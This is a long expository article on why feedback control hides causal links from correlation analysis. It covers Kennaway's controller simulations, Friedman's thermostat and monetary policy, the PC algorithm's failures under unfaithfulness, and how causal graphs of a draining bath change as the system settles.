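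C rises while Y is below the reference value, falls while Y is above it, and stays constant when the two are equal. Engineers call this an integrating controller because its action is the sum of past errors. The constant k, called the gain, sets how fast the controller responds.

Kennaway set y* to 0 and k to 100 per second. Suppose D suddenly jumps from 0 to 1. Y also jumps to 1, and C begins to fall at 100 units per second, slowing as Y approaches 0. After a hundredth of a second, 37% of the error remains, and after five hundredths, less than 1%. C settles at −1, which exactly offsets D, although the controller responded only to Y.

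In the simulation, D varied smoothly and randomly with a standard deviation of 1, over periods of about a second, so the controller had plenty of time to respond. The run covered 1,000 seconds in steps of a thousandth of a second. D varied 23.2 times as much as Y.

| Pair | Direct causal link | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Control action (C) and controlled variable (Y) | Yes, in both directions | 0.002 |
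| Disturbance (D) and controlled variable (Y) | Yes | 0.043 |
| Control action (C) and disturbance (D) | No | −0.999 |

Kennaway treats any correlation below about 0.05 as indistinguishable from zero, because the correlation between unrelated disturbances of this kind often reaches around 0.02 by chance. By that standard, Y is correlated with neither D nor C, although it has a direct causal link with each. D affects C only through Y, yet D and C are almost perfectly correlated.

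However, the correlation of 0.043 is probably not due to chance. C and Y are uncorrelated in this system, so the covariance of D and Y equals the variance of Y. Their correlation is therefore the standard deviation of Y divided by that of D, which is 1/23.2, or 0.043. If the controller had only halved the standard deviation, the correlation would have been 0.5. The correlation measures how much of the disturbance remains in Y, so it shrinks as control improves.

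A system that is merely stable behaves differently from a controller. Kennaway's example is a ball resting in a bowl. If someone pushes the ball steadily, it moves up the side until gravity balances the push. A harder push moves it further, so the ball's position correlates with both the push and the restoring force. The controller brings Y back to the reference value and holds it there for as long as the push lasts.

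The pattern is much the same when the action takes time to reach Y, provided the gain is low enough to keep the loop stable. Kennaway also found it with a controller whose action was proportional to the current error, in a setting where the action's effects built up over time and the reference value varied. The controller computed its action only from Y and the reference value, yet the action's correlations with them were −0.041 and 0.034.

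Letting the reference value vary in the first system restored a correlation of about 0.72 between the action and Y, because the controller had to move Y to follow the reference. Likewise, a driver who passes through several speed limits will produce some correlation between accelerator and speed. But the action's correlation with the error, the only thing driving it, was still −0.002.

An analyst who measures most of the disturbance may still be unable to reconstruct Y accurately. Y equals C + D exactly, so an analyst who measured both could reconstruct it perfectly. Kennaway considered a case where the analyst could measure only part of D, and the unmeasured part had a tenth of D's variance. The correlation between Y and the analyst's reconstruction dropped from 1 to 0.132, because the unmeasured part, though small compared with D, was about seven times as large as the variation left in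 Y.

Kennaway then made the disturbances change faster than the controller could respond. He cut the gain to 1, so that the controller needed about a second to settle, and had the disturbances change within about a tenth of a second. The controller removed little of the variation, so Y mostly followed D and the two correlated strongly, while C no longer mirrored D. C and Y still had zero correlation, so the failure of control did not make the action's effect any easier to see.

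### A variable and its own rate of change

The remaining zero correlation has a different explanation, which doesn't depend on whether control works. In Kennaway's first system, Y determines how fast C changes. He proves that, under mild conditions, a variable that stays within fixed limits has zero correlation with its own rate of change.

The tide, for example, passes the two-metre mark on its way up as often as on its way down, so one cannot infer from a depth of two metres whether the water is rising. The same is true at every other depth.

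The proof takes only a few lines. Let x be the variable, measured from its average, and let x′ be its rate of change. Their covariance over some period is the average of x × x′. But x × x′ is the rate of change of ½x², so adding it up over the period gives

½ × (x at the end)² − ½ × (x at the start)²

If x ends where it started, this is zero, and so is the correlation. If x only stays within limits, the difference cannot exceed a certain size however long the period is, so the average shrinks towards zero as the period gets longer. The theorem does not apply to a quantity that grows exponentially, because it has no upper limit, and its correlation with its own rate of change is 1.

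Kennaway's physical example is a capacitor, a component that stores electric charge. The current into it is proportional to the rate of change of the voltage across it. An experimenter who sets the voltage causes the current and can make it follow any smooth path within the limits of the equipment, but voltage and current have zero correlation. This system has only one causal link, so no opposing influences could cancel. If the experimenter sets the current instead, the current causes the voltage, and the correlation is again zero.

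A better statistic can sometimes find the link. If the voltage follows a sine wave, a plot of current against voltage traces an ellipse, which shows that the two are related. If the voltage varies randomly and the experimenter takes readings too far apart, the plot is a shapeless cloud. Kennaway points out that every other measure of association then goes to zero along with the correlation, and only more frequent readings can reveal the link.

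### Kareken and Solow, Friedman and Rowe

Economists first used the argument about control against Milton Friedman, decades before they named it after him. Friedman had argued from historical records and regressions that money had powerful effects on the economy. In "Lags in Monetary Policy" (1963), John Kareken and Robert Solow objected to judging the power of monetary policy from such correlations. They imagined a Federal Reserve that varied the money supply to offset every disturbance and kept economic activity perfectly level. An observer would see money rise and fall while the economy stayed steady, and would presumably conclude that monetary policy had no effect. That conclusion would be "precisely the opposite of the truth", in the passage that Cochrane (1994), in *[What Ends Recessions?]: Comment*, quotes.

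James Tobin showed the converse in 1970, as Cochrane recounts. A model in which money had no effect on output could still produce the evidence Friedman relied on. Romer and Romer (1989) explain in *Does Monetary Policy Matter?* that firms planning to expand may borrow first, so the money stock rises before output does without causing the rise. The presence or absence of a correlation between money and output therefore does not show by itself whether money affects output. Maurice Peston soon devoted a paper in *Economica* to the problem, *The correlation between targets and instruments* (1972).

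Friedman's thermostat came much later, in his 2003 newspaper article, and he used it to praise the Federal Reserve. His reasoning started from an equation that he called a truism:

money × velocity = price level × output

Velocity is the number of times a year that the average dollar is spent. To keep prices stable, the Fed has to offset changes in velocity and output by changing the quantity of money. Friedman reported that velocity rose sharply until 1997, when it was nearly 20% above its trend, and then fell back. The Fed held money growth to 3.2% a year during the rise and let it reach 7.5% a year during the fall, and inflation stayed low and fairly stable throughout.

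These figures have the same pattern as the house, with velocity as the weather, money growth as the air conditioning and inflation as the indoor temperature. Money growth more than doubled without a matching rise in inflation, and someone looking only at those two series might have decided that money no longer affected prices. In the article, Friedman compared the Fed to a thermostat, but he did not mention this mistake, correlations or a car.

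The example of the car on the hills comes from Nick Rowe's 2012 post, which made "Milton Friedman's thermostat" a common name for the argument. Rowe described both a skilled driver, who produces zero correlations, and a driver who underestimates hills. The second driver presses the accelerator too little on the way up, so the car slows even as the driver presses the pedal further. This driver is like the resident of the house who uses 0.9 degrees of cooling where 1 is needed. Rowe also argued that including both pedal and hill in a regression doesn't solve the problem, but Shalizi disagrees.

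The American Prospect, which reproduced much of the post, includes the case of a hill so steep that the car slows even with the pedal on the floor. This suggests that the driver had been relying on the pedal to hold the speed and has now run out of power, not that the pedal is useless. The magazine applies the idea to election campaigns. Campaign staff respond to bad news much as a driver responds to a hill, and if both sides are competent, their efforts may largely offset each other and appear to make no difference. A tactic that often precedes defeat may likewise be the best one available to a candidate in serious trouble. This is plausible, but the magazine offers it as an analogy and has no data on how much campaigns offset each other.

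### Does the argument assume its conclusion?

A sceptic can object that a useless instrument would leave exactly the same records. Everyone who hears about Rowe's car already knows what an accelerator does. Without that knowledge, they would naturally conclude from a constant speed that neither the pedal nor the hills affect it. The story about the skilled driver assumes the point in dispute unless there is separate evidence that the pedal works, and that evidence would make the story unnecessary. Worse, the story could excuse any failed policy, since the policy's defenders can always say that things would otherwise have gone badly.

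Suppose the house had a second dial in the hall that was connected to nothing. If the resident also turned it up on hot days, making separate errors in setting it, its setting would have a correlation of 0.995 with the outdoor temperature and zero with the indoor temperature. For the real air conditioner, the correlations are 0.995 and −0.07. Nobody could reliably tell the two apart from these correlations over a single summer.

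The objection is right that the missing correlation is not evidence that an instrument works. But the argument supports a weaker conclusion, that the missing correlation is not good evidence that the instrument doesn't work either. Someone who thought there was a 30% chance that the dial was connected before seeing the records should still think the chance is about 30% after seeing a correlation near zero. Kareken and Solow recognised this limit. In another passage that Cochrane quotes, they wrote that nobody can draw conclusions about the effects of monetary policy without some hypothesis about what would have happened if the authorities had acted differently.

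In the house, that hypothesis is easy to support because the indoor temperature rose and fell with the weather before the resident had any cooling. It is steady now, so something is offsetting the weather. This doesn't show which of the two dials is responsible, but the resident can find out by turning them off one at a time on a hot afternoon.

Friedman's argument about the Fed is harder to check because nobody observes velocity directly. Economists calculate it by dividing the value of output by the money stock, so if money growth speeds up while prices and output grow steadily, measured velocity has to fall. This would happen even if money had no effect on prices. The fact that money and velocity moved in opposite directions therefore cannot show that the Fed was offsetting changes in velocity.

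Friedman's better evidence was the contrast with the decades before 1985, when both money growth and inflation had been erratic. He noted that central banks in many countries improved at about the same time, whether or not they had adopted inflation targets. He thought this was because they had all abandoned the same mistaken theory, but some other change that affected all these countries might also explain the improvement.

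Economists can't switch off a central bank as an experiment, so Romer and Romer looked in the historical record for times when monetary policy had shifted for reasons unrelated to the state of output. If monetary policy affects output, output should be unusually low after a shift towards tighter policy. They were following Friedman and Anna Schwartz, who had identified several such episodes between the wars, including October 1931, when the Fed raised interest rates in the middle of a depression to stop gold leaving the country. Romer and Romer suspected that Friedman and Schwartz had unintentionally searched harder for monetary shocks before slumps than at other times, so they made their own list of dates after 1945 when the Fed had apparently decided to bring inflation down. Cochrane doubted that even these decisions were independent of output, pointing out that the Fed had never decided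 to reduce inflation in the depth of a depression.

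## Why causal discovery algorithms misread controlled systems

Romer and Romer already had one cause and one effect in mind. Researchers often know much less. They may have measurements of hundreds of genes and little idea which genes regulate which. A causal discovery algorithm takes such data and returns a causal graph, or several graphs that fit equally well. Many of these algorithms assume faithfulness, which a controller in the system can violate, so they can return a wrong graph however much data they have.

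PC is one of the oldest causal discovery algorithms. It is constraint-based, meaning it tests which variables are independent and rules out every graph that conflicts with the results.

### How the PC algorithm works

*Detection of Unfaithfulness and Robust Causal Inference* (Zhang and Spirtes, 2008) sets out the two assumptions that PC needs. Under one of them, the Markov condition, adjusting for a variable's direct causes makes the variable independent of everything it does not affect. For example, someone who already knows the air pressure learns nothing more about a coming storm from a barometer's needle. The condition is plausible only if the data include every common cause of the variables.

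The Markov condition excludes very little by itself. A graph with a link between every pair of variables implies no independence, so it is compatible with any data. Faithfulness adds the assumption that the graph implies every independence in the data. Under both assumptions, each independence in the data shows that a link is missing from the graph.

PC begins with a link between every pair of variables. It removes the link between two variables if they are independent, either without adjustment or after adjusting for some of the others, and records which variables it adjusted for. In the barometer example, the needle and the storm are correlated but become independent after adjusting for pressure, so PC removes the link between them and keeps the links between pressure and each of them.

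PC then looks for directions in chains such as X – M – Z, where X and Z have no link. If M is a common effect, X → M ← Z, the two ends are independent until one adjusts for M. Rain and a sprinkler on a timer are unrelated, but if the lawn is wet and it has not rained, the sprinkler has probably been on. In every other arrangement of the arrows, the ends are dependent until one adjusts for M. So if PC found X and Z independent without adjusting for M, it points both arrows at M. In the barometer example it did adjust for pressure, so it can only rule out a common effect and leaves the directions open.

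### PC in the cooled house

Suppose we run PC on enough daily records from the cooled house to measure every correlation accurately. In the true graph, outdoor temperature (D) affects cooling (C), and both affect indoor temperature (Y). Because these relations are linear, PC tests for independence by checking whether a correlation is zero.

| Pair | Adjusting for | Correlation | What PC does |
|---|---|---|---|
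| D and Y | Nothing | 0 | Removes the link |
| D and C | Nothing | 0.995 | Keeps the link |
| C and Y | Nothing | −0.07 | Keeps the link |
| D and C | Y | 0.998 | Keeps the link |
| C and Y | D | −0.71 | Keeps the link |
| D and Y | C | 0.71 | Never runs this test |

This leaves the chain D – C – Y. PC did not have to adjust for C to make D and Y independent, so it points both arrows at C:

*outdoor temperature → cooling ← indoor temperature*

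In this graph, the indoor temperature affects the cooling and has no causes of its own. PC has missed one arrow and reversed another. Anyone who relied on the graph would expect the house to stay at 22 °C with the cooling off, but on a 36 °C day it would heat up to about 36 °C.

Nothing in the data reveals the mistake. Shalizi's exercises include regressing the cooling on both temperatures, which gives the equation that the wrong graph needs. With the standard deviations used earlier, it is

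C = (D − 22) − 0.5 × (Y − 22) + error

where the error has a standard deviation of 0.71 °C. Drawing D and Y independently and calculating C from this equation reproduces every average, standard deviation and correlation in the real records. If the variables are normally distributed, the right and wrong models cannot be told apart by any test on such records. As a description of the resident, the equation is absurd, since it has the resident turning the cooling down when the house is warm. But PC has no information about what the variables are.

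With less data, PC tends to miss the link between C and Y as well. At 800 readings, a test at the usual threshold misses the correlation of −0.07 about half the time. Detecting it nine times in ten takes about 2,100 readings, or nearly six years of data. When the test misses it, PC's graph shows indoor temperature with no connection to anything. After adjusting for D, the correlation is −0.71, which about ten readings would be enough to detect. But PC stops testing a pair as soon as one test finds the two variables independent, so it doesn't get to the adjusted test.

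### How likely is an exact cancellation?

PC goes wrong in the house because the weather's direct effect on the indoor temperature and its effect through the cooling cancel exactly. The usual defence of faithfulness is that such a coincidence has probability zero. Each combination of strengths for the three arrows is a point in three-dimensional space, and the combinations that cancel form a surface. A surface has no volume, so strengths drawn at random from a continuous range have no chance of landing on it. *Causality for VARMA processes with instantaneous effects* (2025) describes the same reasoning for a family of time-series models.

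*When to expect violations of causal faithfulness and why it matters* (Andersen 2013) argues that the premise about random drawing is the weak part. Rational numbers also take up none of the number line, yet people use them constantly because they do not choose numbers at random. Natural selection is not random either. Animals whose bodies failed to offset changes in their surroundings tended to die, so the survivors are disproportionately those whose internal effects nearly cancel.

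Andersen's example is a group of sea slugs that live in estuaries, where the salinity changes with the tides. They can seal off their outer covering, and two kinds of pump in their muscle cells move ions in and out. Andersen argues that salinity outside and inside the animal are therefore independent over the range it normally meets, even though one affects the other in several ways. But the evidence for complete independence is thin, because the physiologists Andersen quotes reported that sodium and potassium concentrations in the cells both fell at low salinity and rose at high salinity.

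People also make effects cancel out deliberately. Weinberger (2023), in *Homeostasis and the Faithless Foundations of Causal Inference*, recounts an example from the philosopher Daniel Steel. City planners improve the roads, expect drivers to speed, and hire just enough police to prevent any extra deaths. If they succeed, better roads have no net effect on deaths. Weinberger adds that real policymakers would more plausibly use feedback, monitoring the number of deaths and responding whenever it drifted.

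The defence is even weaker for feedback systems, because feedback can cause the violation without finely tuned effects. In Kennaway's first simulated system, the action and Y have zero correlation at any gain, so choosing the gain at random would not avoid the violation.

### Near-cancellation in finite samples

Near-cancellation can hide a link almost as well as exact cancellation. In *Geometry of the faithfulness assumption in causal inference*, Uhler, Raskutti and colleagues (2013) therefore studied a stricter assumption, that every correlation the graph does not force to be zero, with or without adjustment for other variables, exceeds some threshold in absolute value. The threshold needs to be roughly 1/√n for a sample of n observations and a fixed number of variables.

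They generated random graphs, 10,000 for each setting, drew the strength of each arrow uniformly between −1 and 1, and counted how many violated the stricter assumption. These are the results for graphs of ten variables in which each variable had two neighbours on average:

| Threshold | Sample size at which 1/√n equals it | Graphs with at least one violation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 100 | Nearly all |
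| 0.01 | 10,000 | About 90% |
| 0.001 | 1,000,000 | About 70% |

Nobody had designed these systems to make effects cancel. But the figures overstate the danger from cancellation, because a single weak arrow also counts as a violation. In a tree, only one route connects any two variables, so no effects can cancel. Yet Uhler and colleagues' formula implies that at least 61% of random ten-variable trees violate the condition at a threshold of 0.1. Missing a weak arrow is usually less serious than missing a strong one.

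To separate the two problems, they repeated the simulations with every arrow's strength at least 0.25, 0.5 or 0.75. Violations became much rarer in trees but stayed about as common in graphs with many routes between the same variables, where strong effects can still offset each other.

A violation also does no harm if the algorithm never runs the test it affects. *On the Number of Conditional Independence Tests in Constraint-based Causal Discovery* (2026) gives an example in which an algorithm recovers as much of the true graph as conditional independence tests can reveal, although the data are unfaithful to it. The algorithm has already identified one variable as downstream, so it never adjusts for that variable and avoids the one misleading test. PC benefits little from this. When Uhler and colleagues counted only violations in the kinds of test that PC needs to find links, the share of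 failing graphs fell only slightly.

Slow measurement can also make dependent variables look independent. Andersen points out that a process which returns to balance within 50 milliseconds will look constant in readings taken every 500 milliseconds. An experimenter could detect the dependence with the right disturbance and faster readings, but choosing them requires some knowledge of the causal graph that the experimenter is trying to find.

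### Detecting unfaithful data

Some violations produce results with contradictory implications. Zhang and Spirtes discuss a story in which a dog bites a terrorist's right hand, so the terrorist presses the detonator with the left. The bite affects which hand presses the button, and pressing the button causes the explosion, but the bomb goes off either way. The bite and the explosion are therefore independent whether or not one adjusts for the hand used. Independence without adjustment implies that both causal arrows point at the hand variable, but independence after adjustment implies that at least one does not.

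A variant called Conservative PC checks for such contradictions and leaves the edges undirected when it finds one. In simulations that Zhang and Spirtes report, it ran almost as fast as PC and was significantly more accurate at moderate sample sizes, even when the data came from faithful systems. It left edges undirected in cases where faithfulness nearly failed.

Conservative PC does not help in the house example, because the wrong graph involves no contradiction. Zhang and Spirtes give a similar medical example. Birth control pills can raise the risk of blood clots, but they also prevent pregnancy, which itself raises the risk. If the two effects cancelled exactly, data on pills, pregnancy and clots would perfectly fit a graph in which pills and clots both influence pregnancy.

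They proved that, given the Markov condition and a mild assumption about unnecessary arrows, every undetectable violation involves a triangle, three variables with a direct link between each pair. This is a problem for studying control, because a controller that senses a disturbance and offsets it creates such a triangle. The disturbance affects both the action and the controlled variable, and the action also affects the controlled variable.

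Measuring another variable between two corners of the triangle can make the violation detectable. In Zhang and Spirtes's example, that variable is the speed of blood flow, which lies between pregnancy and clots. In the house, the analyst could record the cooling the machine actually delivers, which differs slightly from the setting. Given enough data, PC would then return a chain from outdoor temperature through setting and delivered cooling to indoor temperature. Because the chain contains no common effect, it implies that the two temperatures are correlated. They aren't, so the analyst would know that faithfulness had failed somewhere, but not which arrow was missing.

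Weaker assumptions have a similar limit. Zhalama, Zhang and Mayer allowed faithfulness to fail outside triangles, and made PC more robust by combining it with elements of an algorithm that scores whole graphs. Another approach, frugality, is to choose the graph with the fewest arrows among those that satisfy the Markov condition. In the house example, this selects a graph with two arrows, but the correct graph has three. Weinberger notes that frugality and related principles fail on a cancelling triangle.

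### Information that rules out the wrong graph

Knowing the order of events helps much more. If the analyst knows that the weather (D) comes first, then the cooling (C), then the indoor temperature (Y), Uhler and colleagues point out that the only remaining question is which direct effects are zero, and faithfulness no longer matters. The correlation between D and Y is 0.71 after adjusting for C, and the correlation between C and Y is −0.71 after adjusting for D, so both arrows are easy to find. This works only because the resident makes mistakes. If the cooling followed the weather exactly, adjusting for one would leave no variation in the other.

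The distribution of the errors can also help rule out the wrong graph. Suppose that the resident's slip, u, and the other indoor fluctuation, e, are each either +1 or −1 degree, with equal probability. If the wrong graph were true, the error in its equation for C would be independent of Y. That error is half of u + e, while Y − 22 is e − u. When the house is at exactly 22 °C, the error is +1 or −1, and when the house is 2 degrees off, the error is 0. The error and Y therefore have zero correlation but are not independent, which rules out the wrong graph. If u and e were normally distributed, the error and Y would be independent and this test would not work. Errors made up of many small influences are often close to normal.

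Experiments provide the most direct information. Mazaheri, Zhang and Uhler (2026) argue in *Relaxing Faithfulness with Intervention-Only Causal Discovery* that cancellations are "very likely in practice" because of control systems, and that researchers should use interventions to find causal links as well as their direction. Their method allows effects to cancel. It assumes only that intervening on a variable changes anything that variable affects by a single direct route, including when the experimenter holds other variables fixed.

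Suppose someone could set the outdoor temperature at the house. Changing it changes the cooling but not the indoor temperature, while changing the cooling changes the indoor temperature. The method infers that outdoor temperature is upstream of cooling and cooling is upstream of indoor temperature, and it treats all three arrows consistent with that order as possible. The next step is to hold the cooling fixed and change the outdoor temperature again. The indoor temperature now changes, so the method keeps the direct arrow from outdoor to indoor temperature.

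Mazaheri and colleagues tested the method on random ten-variable graphs with about 25 arrows each. When paths cancelled, two established methods that also used interventions made about 15 to 19 errors per graph, while theirs recovered most of the structure. Their method had no advantage when the interventions were weak compared with the noise. It requires that no hidden variable affects two of the measured ones and that the graph has no loops.

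### Loops and time series

The last condition excludes every closed loop, including a household thermostat's. The PC algorithm also assumes that there are no loops, and its output for Kennaway's first system is wrong about every pair of variables. It removes both of Y's links because it treats their small correlations as zero, and it keeps only the link between the action and the disturbance, which have no direct connection. Some philosophers would blame the ban on loops, not faithfulness, for these errors. Weinberger attributes that view to Boone, but observes that faithfulness needs a new definition once a graph contains loops.

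Kennaway examined several methods that do allow loops or change over time, and found that each had a condition that excluded controllers:

- A 2008 method by Lacerda and colleagues requires a variable's direct effect on its own next value to be less than 1. An integrating controller adds a correction to its previous action, so the effect is exactly 1.
- Itani and colleagues, also in 2008, required the distribution of each variable given its direct causes to determine the whole joint distribution. In Kennaway's system, the action has the same distribution whatever the value of Y, so these distributions fit any correlation between action and disturbance, including zero.
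- Voortman and colleagues' 2010 method learns from changes in variables over time, but its guarantees assume faithfulness, which they acknowledged fails at equilibrium.

*TCD-Arena* (2026), a benchmark for time-series methods, makes such failures easier to study. It gradually weakens the dependence between two causally linked variables by adding an opposing path, either instantaneous or delayed, through a third variable. The opposing path does not form a loop, so this setup is closer to the resident who checks the weather than to a thermostat.

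Convergent cross mapping, which George Sugihara and colleagues introduced in 2012, does not test for independence. *When Dependence Disappears* recommends such methods for systems in which an effect changes sign, such as predators and prey that affect each other differently as their numbers collapse and recover. The method represents each moment by one variable's recent history and finds other moments with a similar history. If another variable also had similar values at those moments, the method classifies the two as causally connected.

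Kennaway concluded that faithfulness-based analysis cannot work on control systems, "however the basic assumptions are weakened". Part of this is true by definition, because a theorem that assumes faithfulness does not apply where faithfulness fails. The survey supports a stronger claim about the methods available at the time. But observations of a controller can still contain causal information, as Kennaway's first system shows.

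In that simulation, the action changes by −0.1 × Y in each thousandth of a second. An analyst with readings that frequent could find a correlation of −1 between Y and the next change in the action. Because Y is the sum of the action and the disturbance, an analyst who had also recorded the whole disturbance could adjust for it and find a perfect correlation between the action and Y. PC would not find this second correlation because it would already have dropped the link between them. A method that used the order of events and adjusted for the disturbance could find the arrows in both directions without assuming faithfulness.

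Real data are seldom good enough for this. An analyst can rarely measure the whole disturbance, and infrequent readings are just as damaging. At one reading per second, the correlation between Y and the next change in the action falls from −1 to about zero, because the controller settles in a hundredth of a second and spends the rest of the interval responding to new disturbances.

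## How causal relations change with time scale under feedback

In Kennaway's simulation, the correlations an analyst would find depended on the interval between readings. In a system with feedback, the correct causal graph can also depend on that interval. The standard example is a bath with the tap running and the drain open.

Suppose water runs in at 10 litres a minute and runs out at a rate equal to the drain size times the depth in centimetres. With a drain of size 2 and a depth of 5 cm, the outflow is also 10 litres a minute, so the depth stays constant. Someone then doubles the drain size to 4. If each centimetre of depth holds 10 litres, the bath behaves like this:

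| Time after the change | Depth (cm) | Outflow (litres a minute) |
|---|---|---|
| Just before | 5 | 10 |
| Just after | 5 | 20 |
| 1 minute | 4.2 | 16.7 |
| 5 minutes | 2.8 | 11.4 |
| 10 minutes | 2.5 | 10.2 |
| In the long run | 2.5 | 10 |

Water leaves the bath faster than it enters, so the depth falls, which slows the outflow until it equals the inflow again. The drain size therefore affects the outflow in the short run but not in the long run. Naftali Weinberger (2025) points out in *Homeostasis and Causal Control* that these claims do not conflict, because the outflow after one minute and the outflow after ten minutes are different variables.

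### Simon's causal ordering

In 1953 the economist Herbert Simon published a method for working out the direction of causation from a set of equations. Scientific laws usually don't specify this direction. For example, the pressure of a fixed amount of gas times its volume is proportional to its temperature, but this equation doesn't show which of the three causes which.

To tell which quantities are causes, we also need to know which ones something outside the system sets. If the gas is in a rigid sealed container in a bath of hot water, the container sets the volume and the water sets the temperature. The equation then determines the pressure, so temperature and volume cause pressure. If the gas is instead under a sliding piston with a weight on top, the weight sets the pressure, so temperature and pressure cause volume.

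Simon's method generalises this reasoning. It begins with the equations that can be solved on their own, puts their solutions into the remaining equations, and repeats. When an equation yields a new variable, the variables in it that already have values are the direct causes of the new one. The method needs only the list of variables in each equation, not the exact formulas. But it also needs causal assumptions, because the analyst has to know what is set from outside and each equation has to describe a separate mechanism.

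Once the depth of the bath has settled, four equations hold:

1. inflow = 10
2. drain size = 4
3. outflow = inflow
4. outflow = drain size × depth

The first two have only one unknown each. The third then gives the outflow, and the fourth gives the depth. The causal graph is

*inflow → outflow → depth ← drain size*

*Causal Ordering in a Mixed Structure* (Iwasaki, 1988) defended the graph in which outflow causes depth as correct for a bath that has settled, though that direction looks odd. Once the bath has settled, outflow has to equal inflow, so opening the drain further cannot change it. Neither the drain size nor the depth can therefore be a cause of the settled outflow.

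Yumi Iwasaki also extended the method to systems that are still changing, and developed the extension with Simon in a 1994 paper, *Causality and Model Abstraction*. In the bath, the third equation gives way to

rate of change of depth = (inflow − outflow) ÷ 10

and the depth at the present moment counts as given, because water takes time to accumulate. Solving the equations in order now produces a more intuitive graph:

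*drain size → outflow ← depth*

*inflow → rate of change of depth ← outflow*

The rate of change determines the depth a moment later, which closes the feedback loop. In the long-run graph, the arrow between depth and outflow points the other way.

### From the short run to the long run

Iwasaki and Simon called the step from the changing system to the settled one equilibration. Dash (2003), in *Caveats for Causal Reasoning with Equilibrium Models*, studied what this operation does to causal graphs. For the bath it has three steps:

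1. Set the rate of change of depth to zero, which turns its equation back into outflow = inflow.
2. Delete the rule that calculates each new depth from the previous one, so that the depth no longer counts as given.
3. Work out the causal ordering again.

An analyst cannot equilibrate just any part of a system. Iwasaki's full model includes the water pressure, which depends on the depth and drives the outflow. Suppose outflow is assumed to match inflow instantly while pressure adjusts slowly. Inflow can affect outflow only through depth and pressure, so outflow cannot settle before they do, and the equations are inconsistent.

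The opposite simplification is to treat a slow variable as fixed from outside. The depth of the bath hardly changes over one second, so an analyst can treat it as fixed and ignore the feedback. Dash found that the bath has four correct equilibrium graphs, depending on how many of its processes have had time to settle. Dash could recover each graph from simulated data by changing the time step.

### Fixing the depth from outside

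The long-run graph makes some useful predictions. For example, opening the tap will increase the outflow in the long run, but widening the drain won't. However, the graph fails if someone holds the depth fixed.

Suppose a second hose adds or removes water to keep the depth at 5 cm while the drain size is 4. The outflow is then 4 × 5 = 20 litres a minute, half from the tap and half from the hose. Someone relying on the long-run graph would expect the outflow to stay at 10, because the graph has no arrow from depth to outflow. The third equation was true only because the depth could change until the outflow matched the tap's inflow.

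Other interventions leave the bath with no equilibrium. If a pump removes 12 litres a minute whatever the depth, the bath loses 2 litres a minute and empties from a depth of 2.5 cm in 12.5 minutes. The long-run graph and its equations wrongly imply that the depth will settle at 12 ÷ 4 = 3 cm. Dash proved that for a class of models with feedback, intervening on certain variables makes the system unstable in this way.

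"Fixing the depth" can mean several things. Blom, van Diepen and Mooij (2020), in *Conditional independences and causal relations implied by sets of equations*, imagine accelerating the bath to change the effective gravity. With the drain size at 4, halving gravity would hold the depth at 5 cm, because 5 cm of water would then press on the drain as hard as 2.5 cm did before. The outflow would stay at 10 litres a minute, as the long-run graph implies. The hose and the change in gravity produce the same depth, but they replace different equations. Blom and colleagues therefore recommend graphs that show equations as well as variables, so that anyone describing an intervention has to specify which mechanism it alters.

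### Dash against Weinberger

Dash's test compares two calculations. One fixes the depth in the short-run model and then lets the rest of the system settle, which gives the correct outflow of 20. The other lets the system settle first and then fixes the depth in the long-run graph, which gives 10. Dash thought the answers should agree, following a principle that Dash and Marek Druzdzel had called the manipulation postulate. Under this postulate, intervening on any variable in a causal graph should at most remove the arrows into that variable. A graph that fails the test gives false predictions about the effects of interventions, and people want causal graphs in order to predict those effects.

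The practical danger is greatest for researchers who have only equilibrium data. Dash simulated baths until they reached equilibrium and ran the PC algorithm on the results, which recovered the long-run graph. A researcher can't tell from that graph that the depth shouldn't be fixed.

In *Intervening and Letting Go*, Weinberger rejects the postulate. Suppose the gas under the sliding piston has a pressure of 3 and a volume of 4, in convenient units. Raising its absolute temperature by a quarter increases the volume to 5 and leaves the pressure at 3. If someone first pins the piston in place, the same temperature rise leaves the volume at 4 and increases the pressure to 3.75. The graph for the free piston does not predict the pressure increase, so it violates the postulate.

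But the graph for the pinned piston does not predict what happens when someone removes the pin. Weinberger argues that the two models are equally limited, and that only one looks faulty because the usual notation has a symbol for fixing a variable but none for releasing it. Each model is valid for its own arrangement, just as the long-run graph of the bath is valid as long as nobody holds the depth, the pressure or the outflow fixed.

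Weinberger also distinguishes a lasting intervention from a brief shock. Throwing a 10-litre bucket of water into the bath once its depth is steady raises the depth from 2.5 to 3.5 cm and the outflow from 10 to 14 litres a minute, but both soon return to their old values, and the long-run graph still applies. Dash had described interventions as shocks, though the formal operation in Dash's proof holds a variable fixed indefinitely.

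Weinberger acknowledges a weakness in the piston example. Putting a weight on the piston is supposed to be an intervention on pressure that affects volume only through pressure. From moment to moment, though, the weight pushes the piston down, and the smaller volume raises the pressure. Weinberger therefore has to defend the long-run arrow from pressure to volume indirectly, by arguing that temperature changes how volume depends on pressure without changing the pressure.

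Both sides would predict the same water levels, so their dispute is largely about which graphs should be called causal. Weinberger's position works well for someone who also has the short-run model, which shows which variables belong to the feedback loop and must be left alone. Weinberger concedes that the long-run graph lacks this information, so Dash's warning still applies to anyone who has learned such a graph from data and knows nothing else about the system.

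### Perfect adaptation

Blom and Mooij (2021), in *Causality and independence in perfectly adapted dynamical systems*, treat the bath as one of a large class of systems. A variable adapts perfectly if it responds at first to a lasting change but then returns to its original value. The outflow adapts perfectly to the drain size, whatever the size before and after the change. Data from settled baths would therefore violate faithfulness to the short-run graph without any fine tuning. In the cooled house, by contrast, the weather's effect disappeared only if the resident offset it exactly.

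Another of their examples is a model of viral infection in which immune cells multiply faster when there are more infected cells, and die at a constant rate. The immune response stops changing only when there are just enough infected cells for immune cells to multiply as fast as they die. If the body starts producing more of the cells that the virus attacks, infections rise at first, but the immune response then grows until the number of infected cells returns to its earlier level.

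Blom and Mooij give a way to find perfectly adapting variables without simulating the system. A variable adapts perfectly if the short-run graph has a route to it from the outside influence and the long-run graph has none, provided the system settles and its short-run effects don't happen to cancel. The test misses some cases, such as a basic enzyme reaction, which it detects only after someone rewrites the equations.

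They then applied the idea to a chain of proteins that carries signals in cells. In the textbook account, RAF activates MEK and MEK activates ERK. Their model adds feedback from ERK to an earlier step, and assumes that the rate at which ERK changes depends on MEK but not on the amount of active ERK:

rate of change of ERK = k × MEK − constant

ERK can settle only when MEK equals the constant divided by k. A drug that makes MEK less effective lowers k, so MEK must settle at a higher level. In the simulation, k fell from 1.1 to 1.0, which by this equation raises MEK by 10%. RAF rose too, because the feedback from ERK had weakened. A simple causal discovery algorithm would infer from such data that MEK causes RAF, the reverse of the textbook direction.

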